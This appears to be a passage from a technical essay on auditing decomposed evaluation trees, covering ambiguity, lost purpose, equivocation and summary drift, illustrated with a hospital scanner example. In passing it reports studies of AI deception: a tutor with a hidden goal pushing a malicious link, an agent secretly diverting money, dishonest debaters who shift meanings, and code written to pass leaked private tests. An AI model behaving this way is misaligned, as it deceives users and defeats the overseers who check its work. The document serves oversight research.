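A system that has to produce a self-contained sentence every time will sometimes guess. Claimify can instead label a sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extract nothing from it, which it does if readers with the same context would probably not agree on one meaning. It gave this label to a sentence that began "According to CNN" and said solar power could dominate the US grid in as little as "10 years from now". The text didn't give the current year, and the prediction might have been the writer's own rather than CNN's.

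Claimify runs this check three times and proceeds only if in at least two runs the sentence is judged to be clear or able to be made clear. If any ambiguity remains, it drops the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. Metropolitansky and Larson leave it to future work to measure how often these decisions are correct.

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a small model that can output "Cannot be decontextualized". The model receives the original question and the two sentences on either side of the sentence it is rewriting, so this output may only mean that the missing fact was further away. Before splitting a sentence into claims, the model identifies relations that the claims must preserve, such as attribution, time, comparison and negation.

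During training, a larger model scored each claim against this checklist:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| It is one complete sentence that makes one verifiable statement. | Required |
| A reader could find the right evidence from the claim alone. | 0.40 |
| It names people, things, events and relations clearly. | 0.30 |
| It includes any time, place, source, condition or scope it depends on. | 0.15 |
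| It adds nothing that was not in the question, sentence or context. | 0.15 |

A claim that fails the required criterion scores zero. Adding the checklist to the other training signals improved later fact-checks by 1.5 points on one test set and 1.1 on another, on a 100-point scale. The weights suit training, where a model learns from partial success, but they give too much partial credit for an audit. A claim that omitted "in adults" but met every other criterion would score 0.85, although the omission could lead the hospital to buy the wrong machine. An auditor should treat each criterion as pass or fail.

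Even experts sometimes disagree about which claims are clear. In one study, three of the researchers judged whether claims from 429 sentences were unambiguous, understandable without context, and non-trivial. All three agreed in 81% of cases. Their disagreement on the rest is a reason to supplement such judgements with a test of outcomes.

### One question in three versions

Suppose the disease in the scanner tree is pneumonia. The parent's question, "How accurate is scanner A?", names the machine but omits the patients, the disease and the kind of accuracy. A repaired version is:

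*In what percentage of children who have pneumonia does scanner A's software detect it?*

The parent supplies the added words because it has the information about whom the hospital treats. An auditor who guessed "in children" would be doing what *Molecular Facts* criticises. Whether this is the percentage the parent needs is a separate matter.

An overloaded version might be:

*In what percentage of children aged 0 to 17 who have pneumonia and attend a 90-bed hospital on the coast does version 4 of the software on scanner A, which won a design award last year and which the board hopes to buy in March, detect it?*

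Probably no study matches this description. Someone answering the subquestion carefully would have to report no evidence, and whoever answers the parent question might conclude that nobody had tested the scanner in children. The additions also create new gaps, because a stranger won't know which year "last year" was or whose board this is.

Someone who knows the context can check each detail by asking whether changing it would change the right answer. The software version might matter, because a later version could be more accurate, but the award and the purchase date would not. The overloaded question has 47 words, which exceeds even the upper end of the 10 to 38 words that William Saunders gave for a low-bandwidth overseer, while the repaired question has 14.

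### Using these checks in an audit

An auditor who sees only the node can't run the outcome test, but a supervisor can run it on a sample. Someone who knows the hospital's situation writes the full version of each sampled question. One person then answers the original question and another answers the full version, and neither sees anything else from the tree. If the answer to the original would be wrong for the full version, as with the 98% from the trial on adults, the original lacked context that matters.

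A third person should answer the original wording again, to show how often people's answers differ even when the wording is the same. Each question therefore needs at least three answers, or 150 for a sample of 50 questions.

For the remaining nodes, the auditor must rely on the list of usual gaps and on imagining a second parent. AI auditors often, but not always, notice missing evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a test in which judges received 300 claims with only irrelevant evidence. A smaller model gave a definite verdict on 43 claims and a larger one on 21. Most of these verdicts matched the same model's verdicts with the right evidence, so the models may have relied on memory. A missing condition is probably harder to notice than missing evidence, because a question like "How accurate is scanner A?" looks complete and a trial on adults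 appears to answer it.

If someone has rewritten a question, the auditor should see both versions. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) gave annotators each claim with and without its added context. Claimify puts some additions in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". An auditor could use the brackets to check whether each addition came from the parent.

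Sentences quoted as evidence need the same care as the question. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a claim that John Smith was the CEO of Company X, for which a search finds the sentence "He served as its CEO from 2006-2010." On its own, this sentence doesn't identify the person or the company. So instead of the sentence alone, the model that gives the verdict receives the whole passage if the sentence came from an original document, or a new summary of the evidence if it came from an intermediate summary. The new summary could contain a mistake, so a human auditor should be able to open the original.

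## Checking that the question still serves the parent's purpose

A clear question can still fail to serve its parent's purpose. The repaired question in the scanner tree was "In what percentage of children who have pneumonia does scanner A's software detect it?" Suppose the hospital's doctors already recognise most cases of pneumonia, and the board wants the software only to catch the cases the doctors miss. The person at the top node knows this but doesn't mention it, because the question seems complete without it.

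Now suppose a trial tested the software on 200 children with pneumonia. Doctors had recognised the disease in 190 of them and missed it in 10. The trial might have had either of these results:

| | Recognised cases detected | Missed cases detected | All cases detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 190 of 190 | 6 of 10 | 98% |
| Result B | 186 of 190 | 10 of 10 | 98% |

The person at the child node should answer "98%" in either case. But with result A the software misses four of the ten children the board wants it to find, and with result B it finds all ten. The hospital might reasonably buy the scanner after B but not after A, and the board can't tell from "98%" which result occurred.

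The fault appears only when someone compares the question with the reason for asking it. The person at the child node has done nothing wrong, and the question is self-contained, since 98% is the correct answer no matter who asks.

### What the auditor has to see

For that comparison, the auditor needs the parent's own question and a note on how the parent plans to use the answer, which here might be "To judge how many missed cases the software would catch." The auditor can then look for a pair of situations, like A and B, in which the child's correct answer is the same but the parent's should differ. The auditor should hold the other subanswers fixed across the pair, because one subanswer rarely settles the parent's question. If such a pair is easy to find, the parent needs to ask a different question or an additional one.

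The person at the parent should write the note when sending the question, because someone who writes it after the answer arrives can describe whatever use fits the answer.

### Ten gardening questions about a malicious link

The clearest experimental case comes from a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues, which tested whether people and an AI model judge better together than either does alone. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, split each question into subtasks, answered them and stated its confidence in each answer. A person had to answer any subtask for which the model's confidence was below 0.8. The model then combined all the answers into a final one. The researchers compared this method with unaided people on 122 questions about which the model had been least confident.

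| Type of question | People alone | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up on the web | 45% | 55% |
| Comprehension of long stories | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Very hard academic questions | 0% | 18% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 28% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science | 50% | 8% |
| Deception: an AI tutor with a hidden goal | 57% | 0% |
| Deception: an agent that may be sabotaging its task | 17% | 0% |
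| Deception: an assistant that may be lying | 100% | 0% |

For the last three types, people read a conversation or a record of an agent's work and answered the question "Is the AI assistant's behavior suspicious?" The percentages imply that the comparison included only 17 such items, and that people alone judged nine of them correctly. With subtasks, the final answer was wrong on all 17. Guessing would have got about half right, so bad luck probably doesn't explain this result, even with so few items.

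The failure is easier to understand from the subtasks. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this into ten subtasks about gardening, such as removing weeds and keeping cats away. In another item, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks covered things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks. No subtask in either item was about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

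The model's confidence didn't show whether a subtask still served the original question. Questions about minor details are easy, so the model answered nearly all of them itself. People received 4.0% of the subtasks for the tutor conversations and 2.3% for the sabotage records, compared with 48.6% for the factual questions. Participants could see the original question beside the subtasks, but the form collected input only on the subtasks, so they had no obvious way to act on their knowledge of the purpose.

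Splitting worked on the factual questions because their parts were separate. Someone can look up when a politician took office and when a film came out, then compare the dates. The gain on the stories probably came instead from directing the model to the relevant passages, since people answered almost none of the story subtasks.

Some failures in the table had causes other than a loss of purpose. The science questions needed expertise that the participants lacked, and the model was often confident in wrong subanswers. But some of the puzzles had a related fault, in which GPT-5-mini translated each character's statement into formal logic with complete confidence but included no subtask for solving the puzzle.

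If a question about suspicious behaviour has ten subquestions about gardening, an auditor who sees the parent and its children should fail the parent at once, but an auditor who sees only one gardening node would rightly pass it. A supervisor who picks one of the 11 nodes at random has only a 1 in 11 chance of picking the parent, so supervisors should pick nodes with children more often than they would at random.

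### A later version that stated the objective

Several of the same researchers then changed the method. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which the model states the overall objective and explains why each subtask is relevant to it. The collapse did not recur. On sabotage records from the same source as before, people were right about 61% of the time alone and about 72% with subtasks. On another test of deception, they were right 47% of the time alone and 48% with subtasks.

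Stating the objective may have helped, but the researchers also changed the model, added questions on which it was confident, and let people review the final answer. They also could not confirm that they had randomly assigned participants to the two conditions.

### What goes missing when one model briefs another

Studies of AI agents that delegate work provide further measurements, because researchers can compare each brief with what the agent writing it knew. For *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had models build AI agents for simulated businesses. In the researchers' own set-up, an orchestrator interviewed a simulated business user, then wrote instructions for a coder. The coder saw only those instructions and the files in a shared workspace.

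Most of the context lost this way is hard to measure, but one kind leaves a trace. A program that reads attached documents has to refer to them by an exact field name, "file_data", which the orchestrator knew. The researchers searched the code and the instructions for this name. They also checked whether the finished agents' replies contained the fields that the business required. They sorted the failures into three categories:

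- *Hand-off loss*: the orchestrator had the field name but never passed it on.
- *Elicitation gap*: the orchestrator never obtained it.
- *Implementation error*: the coder received it and still got it wrong.

Hand-off loss affected 29 of 292 builds, or 9.9%. All 29 cases involved attachments, which only three of the seven tasks used, so the rate for those tasks was 23%. The reply fields also had 25 failures; 19 were elicitation gaps and 6 were implementation errors.

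One task, building an agent that checks documents for breaches of policy, accounted for 24 of the 29 losses. In one of these builds, the orchestrator told the coder that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The coder tried three wrong field names, and the finished agent never received the contract it was supposed to review. On this task, builds with a hand-off loss scored 0.18 on average and the rest scored 0.44. The loss probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because weaker models lost the field name more often and might have scored lower anyway. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, two of the stronger models, never lost it.

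The 9.9% is a lower bound. If the orchestrator passed the name on only after the coder had written the code, the researchers counted the failure as an implementation error. They also couldn't count forgotten business rules or answers from the user, because these have no exact wording to search for.

In *PerspectiveGap*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of information. They gave 33 models descriptions of teams of two to six agents, each with a shuffled list of 7 to 13 pieces of information, and asked which pieces each agent needed. One piece was background that several agents shared. Averaged over 27 of the models, this background was left out for 12 to 39% of the agents doing the work and 17 to 45% of the agents reviewing it, depending on how the team was organised. The rate was higher for reviewers in nine of the ten kinds of team. This is a bad sign for audits, because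 reviewers are the agents in these teams most like auditors.

The models also gave agents information meant for others, or for nobody, about 2.2 times per team on average (reported as 217.9%, though it is a count). Even GPT-5.5, the best model, did so about once in every two teams. Some of these leaks could do real harm. For example, a coder who receives the private tests can write code that passes them without solving the problem. However, the researchers scored only the briefs, without running the agents, and decided themselves what each agent needed.

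Information also gets lost when a child node returns its answer to its parent. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) compared a single model that searched the web with a pair in which an orchestrator sent questions to a searcher and saw only its final answers. On items where a website refused access, single models were right about 73% of the time. The pairs were right 54% of the time when the orchestrator had to delegate everything and 52% when it could choose. A single model sees the refusal and can try another source, but an orchestrator that receives only an answer may have no sign that anything went wrong.

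The researchers then told searchers to report any page they couldn't open. On questions about economic growth, this instruction raised GPT-5's accuracy from 35% to 44% when it had to delegate, still far below the 89% it reached alone. The same instruction lowered the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, a smaller OpenAI model, from 73% to 64%. Reporting a failure evidently helps only if the parent uses the report well.

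The same study has an example of a correct answer to the wrong question. A user wanted the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, as orchestrator, instead asked the searcher about Lord Huron's song of the same name, and the searcher correctly replied "2015". The searcher never saw the user's list of five titles, all books, which might have suggested that the song was the wrong work.

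Mistakes like this were common when the subject was unfamiliar. When GPT-5 described a book published after its training data ended and said whether it was a book, a film or something else, it was right only 4 to 6% of the time, compared with 76 to 93% for older books.

### What carries over to auditing a node

The studies of briefing looked at agents doing work rather than auditing nodes, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often an evaluation tree loses its purpose. Newer models may also lose fewer details, since two of them never lost the field name in *AppSci-Bench*.

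The relation between the two sides does carry over, because whoever writes a question knows things its reader doesn't, and the reader usually can't tell from the question what is missing. An auditor who sees only the child's side has the same difficulty. One who sees both sides can look for the missing detail as Srivastava and colleagues did, first in what the parent knew and then in what the parent sent. This is harder with a purpose than with a field name. People can express a purpose in many ways, so the auditor has to compare meanings instead of relying on a text search.

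### Deciding where the fault lies

With small changes, the three categories from *AppSci-Bench* become a procedure for an auditor who has the parent's question, the note on its planned use, the question sent down, the answer, and a record of what each side had read:

1. Before reading the subanswer, write down what the parent needs to know.
2. Decide whether a correct answer to the question sent down would supply it. If so, the question is sound, and the auditor can check the child's answer against it.
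3. If not, name the missing detail and look for it in what the parent had when it sent the question. If the detail is there, the fault lies in the parent's question.
4. If the detail isn't there, the fault is missing knowledge, and the auditor should look further up the tree or ask whoever set the main question.

| Case | Did the parent have the detail? | Did the parent send it? | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
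| Ten gardening questions about a suspicious tutor | Yes | No | Parent's question |
| The parent knows the board cares about missed cases but asks about all cases | Yes | No | Parent's question |
| The same question, but the board never explained what it wanted | No | No | Missing knowledge |
| The question says "in children" and the child cites a trial on adults | Yes | Yes | Child's answer |

The auditor should also check when the detail was sent. If it reached the child after the child had answered, the fault is still the parent's, although *AppSci-Bench* would have counted it against the coder.

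Some cases have more than one fault. GPT-5 lacked knowledge of *The Night We Met* and also presented a guess about it as fact. Asking about "the work called *The Night We Met*" would have left the searcher free to find the novel. The child can also be at fault. In another case, GPT-5 asked about a film called *The Calamity Club*, which is a 2026 novel. The searcher came across the novel three times but still guessed "1913". A child that finds evidence against an assumption in its question, or can't open the source it needs, should report this in its answer.

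Missing knowledge may be the most common of the three faults when the person at the top has to explain what they want. In *AppSci-Bench*, the best model obtained only 65% of the requirements that the business user could have given it, while human participants obtained 83%. When the researchers supplied every requirement at the start, average scores rose by 7 to 20 points in all four comparisons, though they didn't test whether chance could explain the rise. Penalising a node for missing knowledge doesn't supply that knowledge, so someone has to obtain it and ask the question again.

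### The cost of showing the purpose

A note about the parent's purpose makes the question longer. "The hospital wants the software to catch cases that its doctors miss" has 12 words, which brings the 14-word question to 26, within Saunders's upper limit of 38. If three levels of the tree each added a note of that length, the total would be 50, which is over the limit. Such notes also undermine Christiano's security argument by revealing more about the parent.

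Often the person at the parent can put the purpose in the question itself instead of in a separate note: "In what percentage of children whose pneumonia a doctor missed does scanner A's software detect it?" This is only two words longer than the version that produced "98%". A separate note is more useful when the person at the parent can't foresee what the child will find and wants whoever answers the question to judge what is relevant.

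Knowing the purpose may also lead the child to give the answer the parent wants. If someone reads in the note that the board hopes to buy the scanner in March, and then finds two trials, they may report the more flattering one. Shi and colleagues found a similar effect. Groups of raters who worked through Gemini's subtasks did better on questions that Gemini had answered correctly by itself. On questions it had answered incorrectly, their accuracy was 21.8%, compared with 36.2% for unassisted groups. These raters saw suggested answers as well as the objective, and the suggestions are the more likely cause, but telling a child which answer its parent hopes for also suggests an answer.

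The note should therefore state the decision and leave out the hoped-for answer, as in "To decide whether the software would catch cases that doctors miss." Some purposes still hint at an answer. For example, people who have to say whether an assistant is suspicious may start to see suspicious behaviour everywhere. To discourage this, Xu and colleagues made sure that about a third of their deception items were innocent. A supervisor can likewise send out some questions with known answers and check whether a child always gives the answer that the purpose suggests.

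An auditor can know a subquestion's purpose even when it isn't given to the child. The parent's auditor already has the parent's question and can use the note to judge whether the subquestion was worth asking. The child's auditor doesn't need the note to check the child's answer against the subquestion.

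## Checking that parent and child mean the same thing by an answer

A parent can misunderstand a child's answer even when the subquestion suits the parent's purpose and the answer is correct. In the budget example, this could happen with the bare "98%" that the middle worker sent to its parent.

### Four meanings of "98% accurate"

Suppose the hospital will scan 10,000 children, and 1% of them, or 100, have pneumonia. "The scanner is 98% accurate" could mean any of these:

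- *Sensitivity*: the scanner flags 98% of the children who have pneumonia.
- *Specificity*: it clears 98% of the children who don't.
- *Overall accuracy*: it is right about 98% of all the children.
- *Predictive value*: 98% of the children it flags have pneumonia.

If 98% is the sensitivity, the scanner flags 98 of the 100 ill children. If its specificity is 90%, it also wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 children without pneumonia. Only 98 of the 1,088 flagged children, about 9%, are then ill.

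If 98% is the specificity, the scanner flags 198 healthy children. With a sensitivity of 90%, it also flags 90 ill ones, so about 31% of the flagged children are ill.

An overall accuracy of 98% allows 200 mistakes among 10,000 children, so the scanner could miss all 100 ill children and wrongly flag 100 others. A scanner that never flagged anyone would score higher, at 99%, because it would be wrong only about the 100 ill children.

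| What 98% measures | Further assumption | Children flagged | Flagged and ill | Ill but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Specificity is 90% | 1,088 | 98 (9%) | 2 |
| Specificity | Sensitivity is 90% | 288 | 90 (31%) | 10 |
| Overall accuracy | Worst case | 100 | 0 (0%) | 100 |
| Predictive value | It flags 50 children | 50 | 49 (98%) | 51 |

The reading determines whether the parent's next step is sound. If the parent concludes that doctors can treat every flagged child without a second test, only the predictive-value reading supports it, because on the sensitivity reading about ten in eleven of those children would get treatment they don't need. The sensitivity reading would instead support the conclusion that doctors need to examine only the flagged children. On the predictive-value reading, doctors who did this might never see 51 of the 100 ill children.

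This shift in meaning can happen even when the child node is answered carefully. Suppose the trial enrolled 100 children with pneumonia and 100 without, and the scanner was right about 98 in each group. All four measures then equal 98%, so there is little reason for the child node's answer to specify which one it reports. At the hospital, where 1% of the children are ill, the same scanner flags 98 ill children and 198 others out of 10,000. Three of the measures are still 98%, but the predictive value falls to 33%.

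### A claim that changes meaning when challenged

Someone who wants a false conclusion to pass can exploit the same gap. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran at OpenAI in late 2019. Two people who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who didn't. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong one by any means. They chose one disputed claim at a time to argue about, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest claim.

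This should have exposed the dishonest debater, because a false argument has a flaw somewhere and the honest debater can direct the debate towards it. But each argument was limited to 250 characters, too few to define an unfamiliar concept exactly, so the dishonest debater could wait for a challenge and then claim to have meant whatever was convenient.

The simplest version has two steps:

1. *X* is true.
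2. *X* implies *Y*.

Therefore *Y*. The trick is to choose an *X* with two reasonable readings:

| Reading of *X* | Is *X* true? | Does *X* imply *Y*? |
|---|---|---|
| *X*₁ | Yes | No |
| *X*₂ | No | Yes |

If the honest debater challenges step 1, the dishonest one defends *X*₁. If the honest debater challenges step 2, the dishonest one switches to *X*₂. Each step is correct under one reading, but neither reading makes both steps correct.

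In one debate, an iceberg with a large air bubble floated in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice does increase, but water spills only if the total displacement increases, and the total, which includes the part due to the air, stays the same. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when claiming that displacement increases, and the ice with its air when concluding that the water spills.

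The scanner tree can have this structure even when every participant is honest. *X* is "the scanner is 98% accurate", and *Y* is "doctors can treat every flagged child without a second test". If "accurate" refers to sensitivity, *X* is true but doesn't imply *Y*, whereas *X* would support *Y* if the word referred to predictive value, but is then false at this hospital.

Barnes and colleagues explain that rejecting ambiguous claims would also penalise the honest debater, who cannot avoid ambiguity in so little space. For example, "the displacement due to the iceberg" has at least eight readings, because it leaves three independent choices open: whether it includes the air, whether it refers to the volume under water or to the effect of the weight, and whether it concerns displaced water alone or displaced air as well.

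They also noticed that several of their own questions were underspecified, but only when they tried to argue for the wrong answers. An auditor can likewise spend a minute arguing against the node's answer. If the argument works only when a word changes meaning, that word needs checking.

### Three checks on a count of prime numbers

Barnes and colleagues use an example about prime numbers to explain their debate format. The dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater supports the claim by splitting the range in two, counting 3 primes "between 0 and 5" and another 2 "between 5 and 10".

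As a tree, this has a parent and two children. An auditor of the parent checks that the two ranges together cover the numbers up to 10 without counting any prime twice or leaving one out. An auditor of each child counts the primes in its range. Everything depends on whether "between" includes the end points:

| Reading of "between" | 3 primes between 0 and 5? | 2 primes between 5 and 10? | Do the two counts add up to the total? |
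|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends included | Yes (2, 3, 5) | Yes (5, 7) | No, 5 counts twice |
| Only the upper end included | Yes (2, 3, 5) | No (7) | Yes |
| Only the lower end included | No (2, 3) | Yes (5, 7) | Yes |
| Neither end included | No (2, 3) | No (7) | No, 5 is missing |

Every column contains a "yes", so each of the three nodes can pass its audit. No row contains three "yes" entries, because the claim at the top is false. Using different readings for the two children doesn't help either. The first count must include the number 5 to reach 3, and the second must include it to reach 2, so their sum counts 5 twice.

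### Some reading for each node, or one reading for all

David Lewis gave the logical reason in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He argued that an ambiguous sentence can be true on some readings without being simply true or false. An argument whose premises are each true on some reading can still have a false conclusion. Suppose Fred is on a riverbank in London. "Fred is at the bank or in Paris" is true if "bank" means the riverbank. "Fred is not at the bank" is true if "bank" means the financial institution. Together, the two sentences seem to prove that Fred is in Paris.

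Valid reasoning preserves truth if each ambiguous expression keeps one meaning throughout the premises and the conclusion. Lewis adds that the reasoner can leave an ambiguity unresolved if every premise is true on all of its readings.

Neither Lewis nor Barnes and colleagues discuss node audits, but their points can be extended to evaluation trees as follows. Let *r* be an assignment of one definite meaning to every question and answer in the tree, and let *P*(*n*, *r*) mean that node *n* passes its audit when everyone uses those meanings. Separate audits of all the nodes can establish only that

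for every *n*, there is some *r* such that *P*(*n*, *r*).

A supervisor who wants to trust the top answer needs something stronger:

there is some *r* such that, for every *n*, *P*(*n*, *r*).

The second statement implies the first, but the first doesn't imply the second. The prime-number tree satisfies the first and fails the second.

Auditing more nodes cannot fix this problem. In the prime-number tree, three auditors can check all three nodes without making a mistake and still approve a false total. This is more likely because people usually, and reasonably, interpret an unclear sentence in a way that makes sense. An auditor who reads "2 primes between 5 and 10" will tend to choose a reading that makes it true, while another auditor checking whether the ranges fit together will tend to choose a reading that makes them fit.

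Recording the readings does close the gap when an answer has only a few. The child's auditor writes down the meaning on which the answer passed. The parent's auditor separately writes down the meaning on which the parent's step relied. Someone then compares the two notes for every link between a parent and a child. For the scanner, the notes might be:

- *Child's auditor*: "Of 100 children with pneumonia, the scanner flags 98."
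- *Parent's auditor*: "Of 100 children whom the scanner flags, 98 have pneumonia."

Both nodes passed, but the link fails because the two percentages have different groups as their base.

This is enough because we can work up from the bottom of the tree. If the audits are correct, each bottom answer is true in its recorded sense. If the parent relied on that sense, its own answer is also true in its recorded sense, and the same reasoning applies at each level above. The person who acts on the top answer must also understand it as the last auditor did. A word can have different meanings in separate branches, as long as each parent uses each answer in the sense its child gave it.

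The comparisons take little work. If ten answers in a tree of 200 nodes have two readings each, there are 1,024 ways to interpret the whole tree, but a supervisor has to compare only ten pairs of notes to find a mismatch in those answers. The conclusion may still be true despite a mismatch, so someone has to check whether the child's answer is also true in the sense that the parent used. In the trial with equal numbers of ill and healthy children, for example, "98%" was true on both readings.

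### Biographies that combine two people

Fact-checking claims separately can miss whether they fit one consistent reading, and Chiang and Lee (2024) measured this gap in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. They asked language models to write short biographies of people with ambiguous names. They collected 500 such names from Wikipedia, each shared by an average of 4.6 people or other subjects, and gave the models five retrieved passages for each name.

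One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer with that name, and the death year to an American football coach with the same name. A standard scoring method called FActScore splits a text into single facts and checks each one against Wikipedia. It gave this biography 100% because each fact was true of at least one person named Dick Hanley.

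Chiang and Lee changed the method to first group the facts a reader would take to be about one person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits the group and checks the whole group against that page alone. When people applied the new method by hand, it gave scores 8 to 16% lower than the old one. The score for a biography of John Hemming that combined three men fell from 100% to 71%. A text about a church leader and a politician who were both named Joseph F. Smith scored 87% with both methods, because it made clear that they were different people.

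The models date from 2023, and newer ones may mix people up less often, but the flaw in the scoring method doesn't depend on the model. A better fact-checker that still examined each fact separately would give the Hanley biography the same 100%.

### When an answer has too many readings

Comparing notes works for "between", which has four relevant readings, but a short description of something complicated may have too many readings to list. Barnes and colleagues show this with a computation whose state is too large for the judge to read. If a state consists of 1,000 binary digits and the debater has room for only 100, the debater's description leaves, on average, at least 2⁹⁰⁰ possible states.

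The dishonest debater claims that the computation goes from *A* to *C* and describes a state *B* halfway through. In the first round, the honest debater can still find the error. Because the claim is false, the exact state that follows from *A* at the halfway point differs in at least one digit from the one that would lead to *C*. The honest debater can ask for that digit of *B* and use the answer to decide which half to challenge.

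After another round or two, the descriptions of the start and the end are also ambiguous. The middle state may then have a huge number of meanings that fit the start and a huge number that fit the end, but none that fit both. The honest debater can no longer find the faulty half with a manageable number of questions. This difficulty led Barnes and colleagues to introduce cross-examination.

Lewis considers a pessimist's more general worry that all language might be ambiguous or vague to some degree, so any note explaining a word will also need explaining. Someone who can't specify the meanings also can't tell whether the premises are true together on any one reading. Lewis had "no firm view" on how often this happens, but thought that people can often make their sentences clear enough for the argument at hand. Logicians still study how to reason when ambiguity remains. Wurm (2025), in *The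 Family of Ambiguity Logics*, investigates systems that extend classical logic with a symbol for ambiguity.

For most nodes, the notes need to rule out only the readings that would change the verdict. For example, "Of 100 children with pneumonia, the scanner flags 98" doesn't define "children", but a supervisor can accept it if every reasonable age limit leads to the same verdict.

### Small changes over many levels

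An answer can also change meaning gradually, without a clear switch at any link. In this invented chain, each person summarises the answer from the level below:

| Level | Answer passed up | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One trial suggests that the software detects about 98% of cases in some age groups. | – |
| 2 | A trial suggests that the software detects 98% of cases in several age groups. | An estimate became exact, and "some" became "several". |
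| 3 | The software detects 98% of cases in most age groups. | A suggestion became a fact, and "several" became "most". |
| 4 | The software detects 98% of cases in children. | "Most age groups" became all children. |

A hurried auditor might accept each change as ordinary shortening, but few people would consider the last sentence a summary of the first.

Checking each link separately can miss errors that build up along a chain. If three notes have exactly the same meaning from one to the next, the first and last also agree, but small differences can add up when auditors ask only whether the meanings are close enough. If each auditor tolerates a change of 5 percentage points, four links can turn 78% into 98%. A supervisor should therefore also compare the answer at the top of a long chain directly with the wording at the bottom. The earlier marriage proposal was different because the whole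 error entered in one step and the levels above repeated it faithfully.

### Experiments on repeated retelling

Several recent experiments have measured this drift by having language models play a version of the game "broken telephone", in which each player passes on what they heard from the previous player.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into other languages and back, up to 100 times. One news item originally described a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. After 100 trips through Thai, it described a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion. Translation through French, German or Dutch distorted the texts much less. In chains that passed through both French and Thai, with two models alternating at random, only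 about 6% of the facts still matched the original after ten rounds.

Such extreme results are probably better evidence about weak translation than about evaluation trees. Some chains also stop changing. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples of repeated rephrasing in which some texts kept drifting and others entered short cycles. Translations to French and back often settled early.

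Loss of hedges is closer to what happens in a tree. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then to paraphrase their own output up to five times. In one radiology example, a model changed chronic lung disease from a possible explanation for a patient's scan to the explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the radiology sentences sound more certain than the original after one paraphrase, and 40% after five. With the scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first paraphrase.

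If each paraphrase had an independent 20% chance of raising the certainty, and nothing lowered it, 67% of texts would sound more certain after five paraphrases (1 − 0.8⁵). The observed share was 40%, so the drift was slower than simple compounding would predict. The measurements are approximate, because a model judged which of two texts sounded more certain, and people agree only weakly on this. But the model's judgements matched the average human view better than a typical individual's did.

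Certainty can fall as well as rise when a text is passed along. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners through chains of 100 steps, repeating each chain 100 times with Gemini 3.0 Flash. The versions ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain, scoring from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale of 0 to 10. By the end, all ten scored close to 4.4, as the tentative texts had become more confident and the overconfident ones less so. An auditor should look for lost certainty as well as lost doubt, since a firm warning may reach the top of the tree as a mild one.

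In another of their chains, a 195-word news article with 26 marked facts shrank to about 50 words and 9 facts, with most of the loss in the first 20 steps. The city's name remained in every run, but hedges and claims tended to disappear after a single step. The models were instructed to share "the important parts", which partly explains the loss. Human readers remembered fewer facts from texts that had been through such chains, but rated them as more credible and polished than the originals. An auditor therefore can't rely on a drifted answer to look suspicious.

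The quantity in an answer can also change between child and parent. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models and counted conclusions that had no stated quantity, used the present tense, or recommended an action, since each of these can make a finding sound broader. The most common shift was from a stated quantity to none. Their example of a sentence without one is "children like sweets", which could mean some, most or all children. A parent that receives such a sentence can use whichever quantity its next step needs.

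Of the 100 medical abstracts sampled, 20 contained such a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. In a separate comparison on full articles, summaries by models had nearly five times the odds of containing one as summaries by expert human writers. The Claude models in the study broadened conclusions much less.

A requirement can stop being treated as binding even when every summary mentions it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, gave AI agents simulated office tasks in which some condition, such as a missing security approval, had to stop an action. One agent identified the condition correctly, and another passed the work on. In one case the message mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality, and the next agent asked to send the document anyway. After simulated compression over several steps, the requirement had weakened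 or disappeared in 97.2% of cases. When the researchers passed it on directly, it always stayed intact. They chose the conditions to put requirements under pressure, so the rate isn't an estimate for ordinary work.

In the scanner tree, "buy it only if a trial in children confirms the result" could become "a trial in children would be useful". A search for "trial in children" would match both versions, though only the first makes the purchase depend on the trial.

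### What reduced the drift

The simplest remedy is to change the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, but the evidence is mixed. Mohamed and colleagues found that facts survived best at temperatures near zero, where the loss stopped after about two rounds. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, a temperature of 0 lowered the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with 0.7. But Belem and colleagues found that the same change made models distort certainty more often, by 9 to 20%. A low temperature may therefore keep more facts but lose more hedges.

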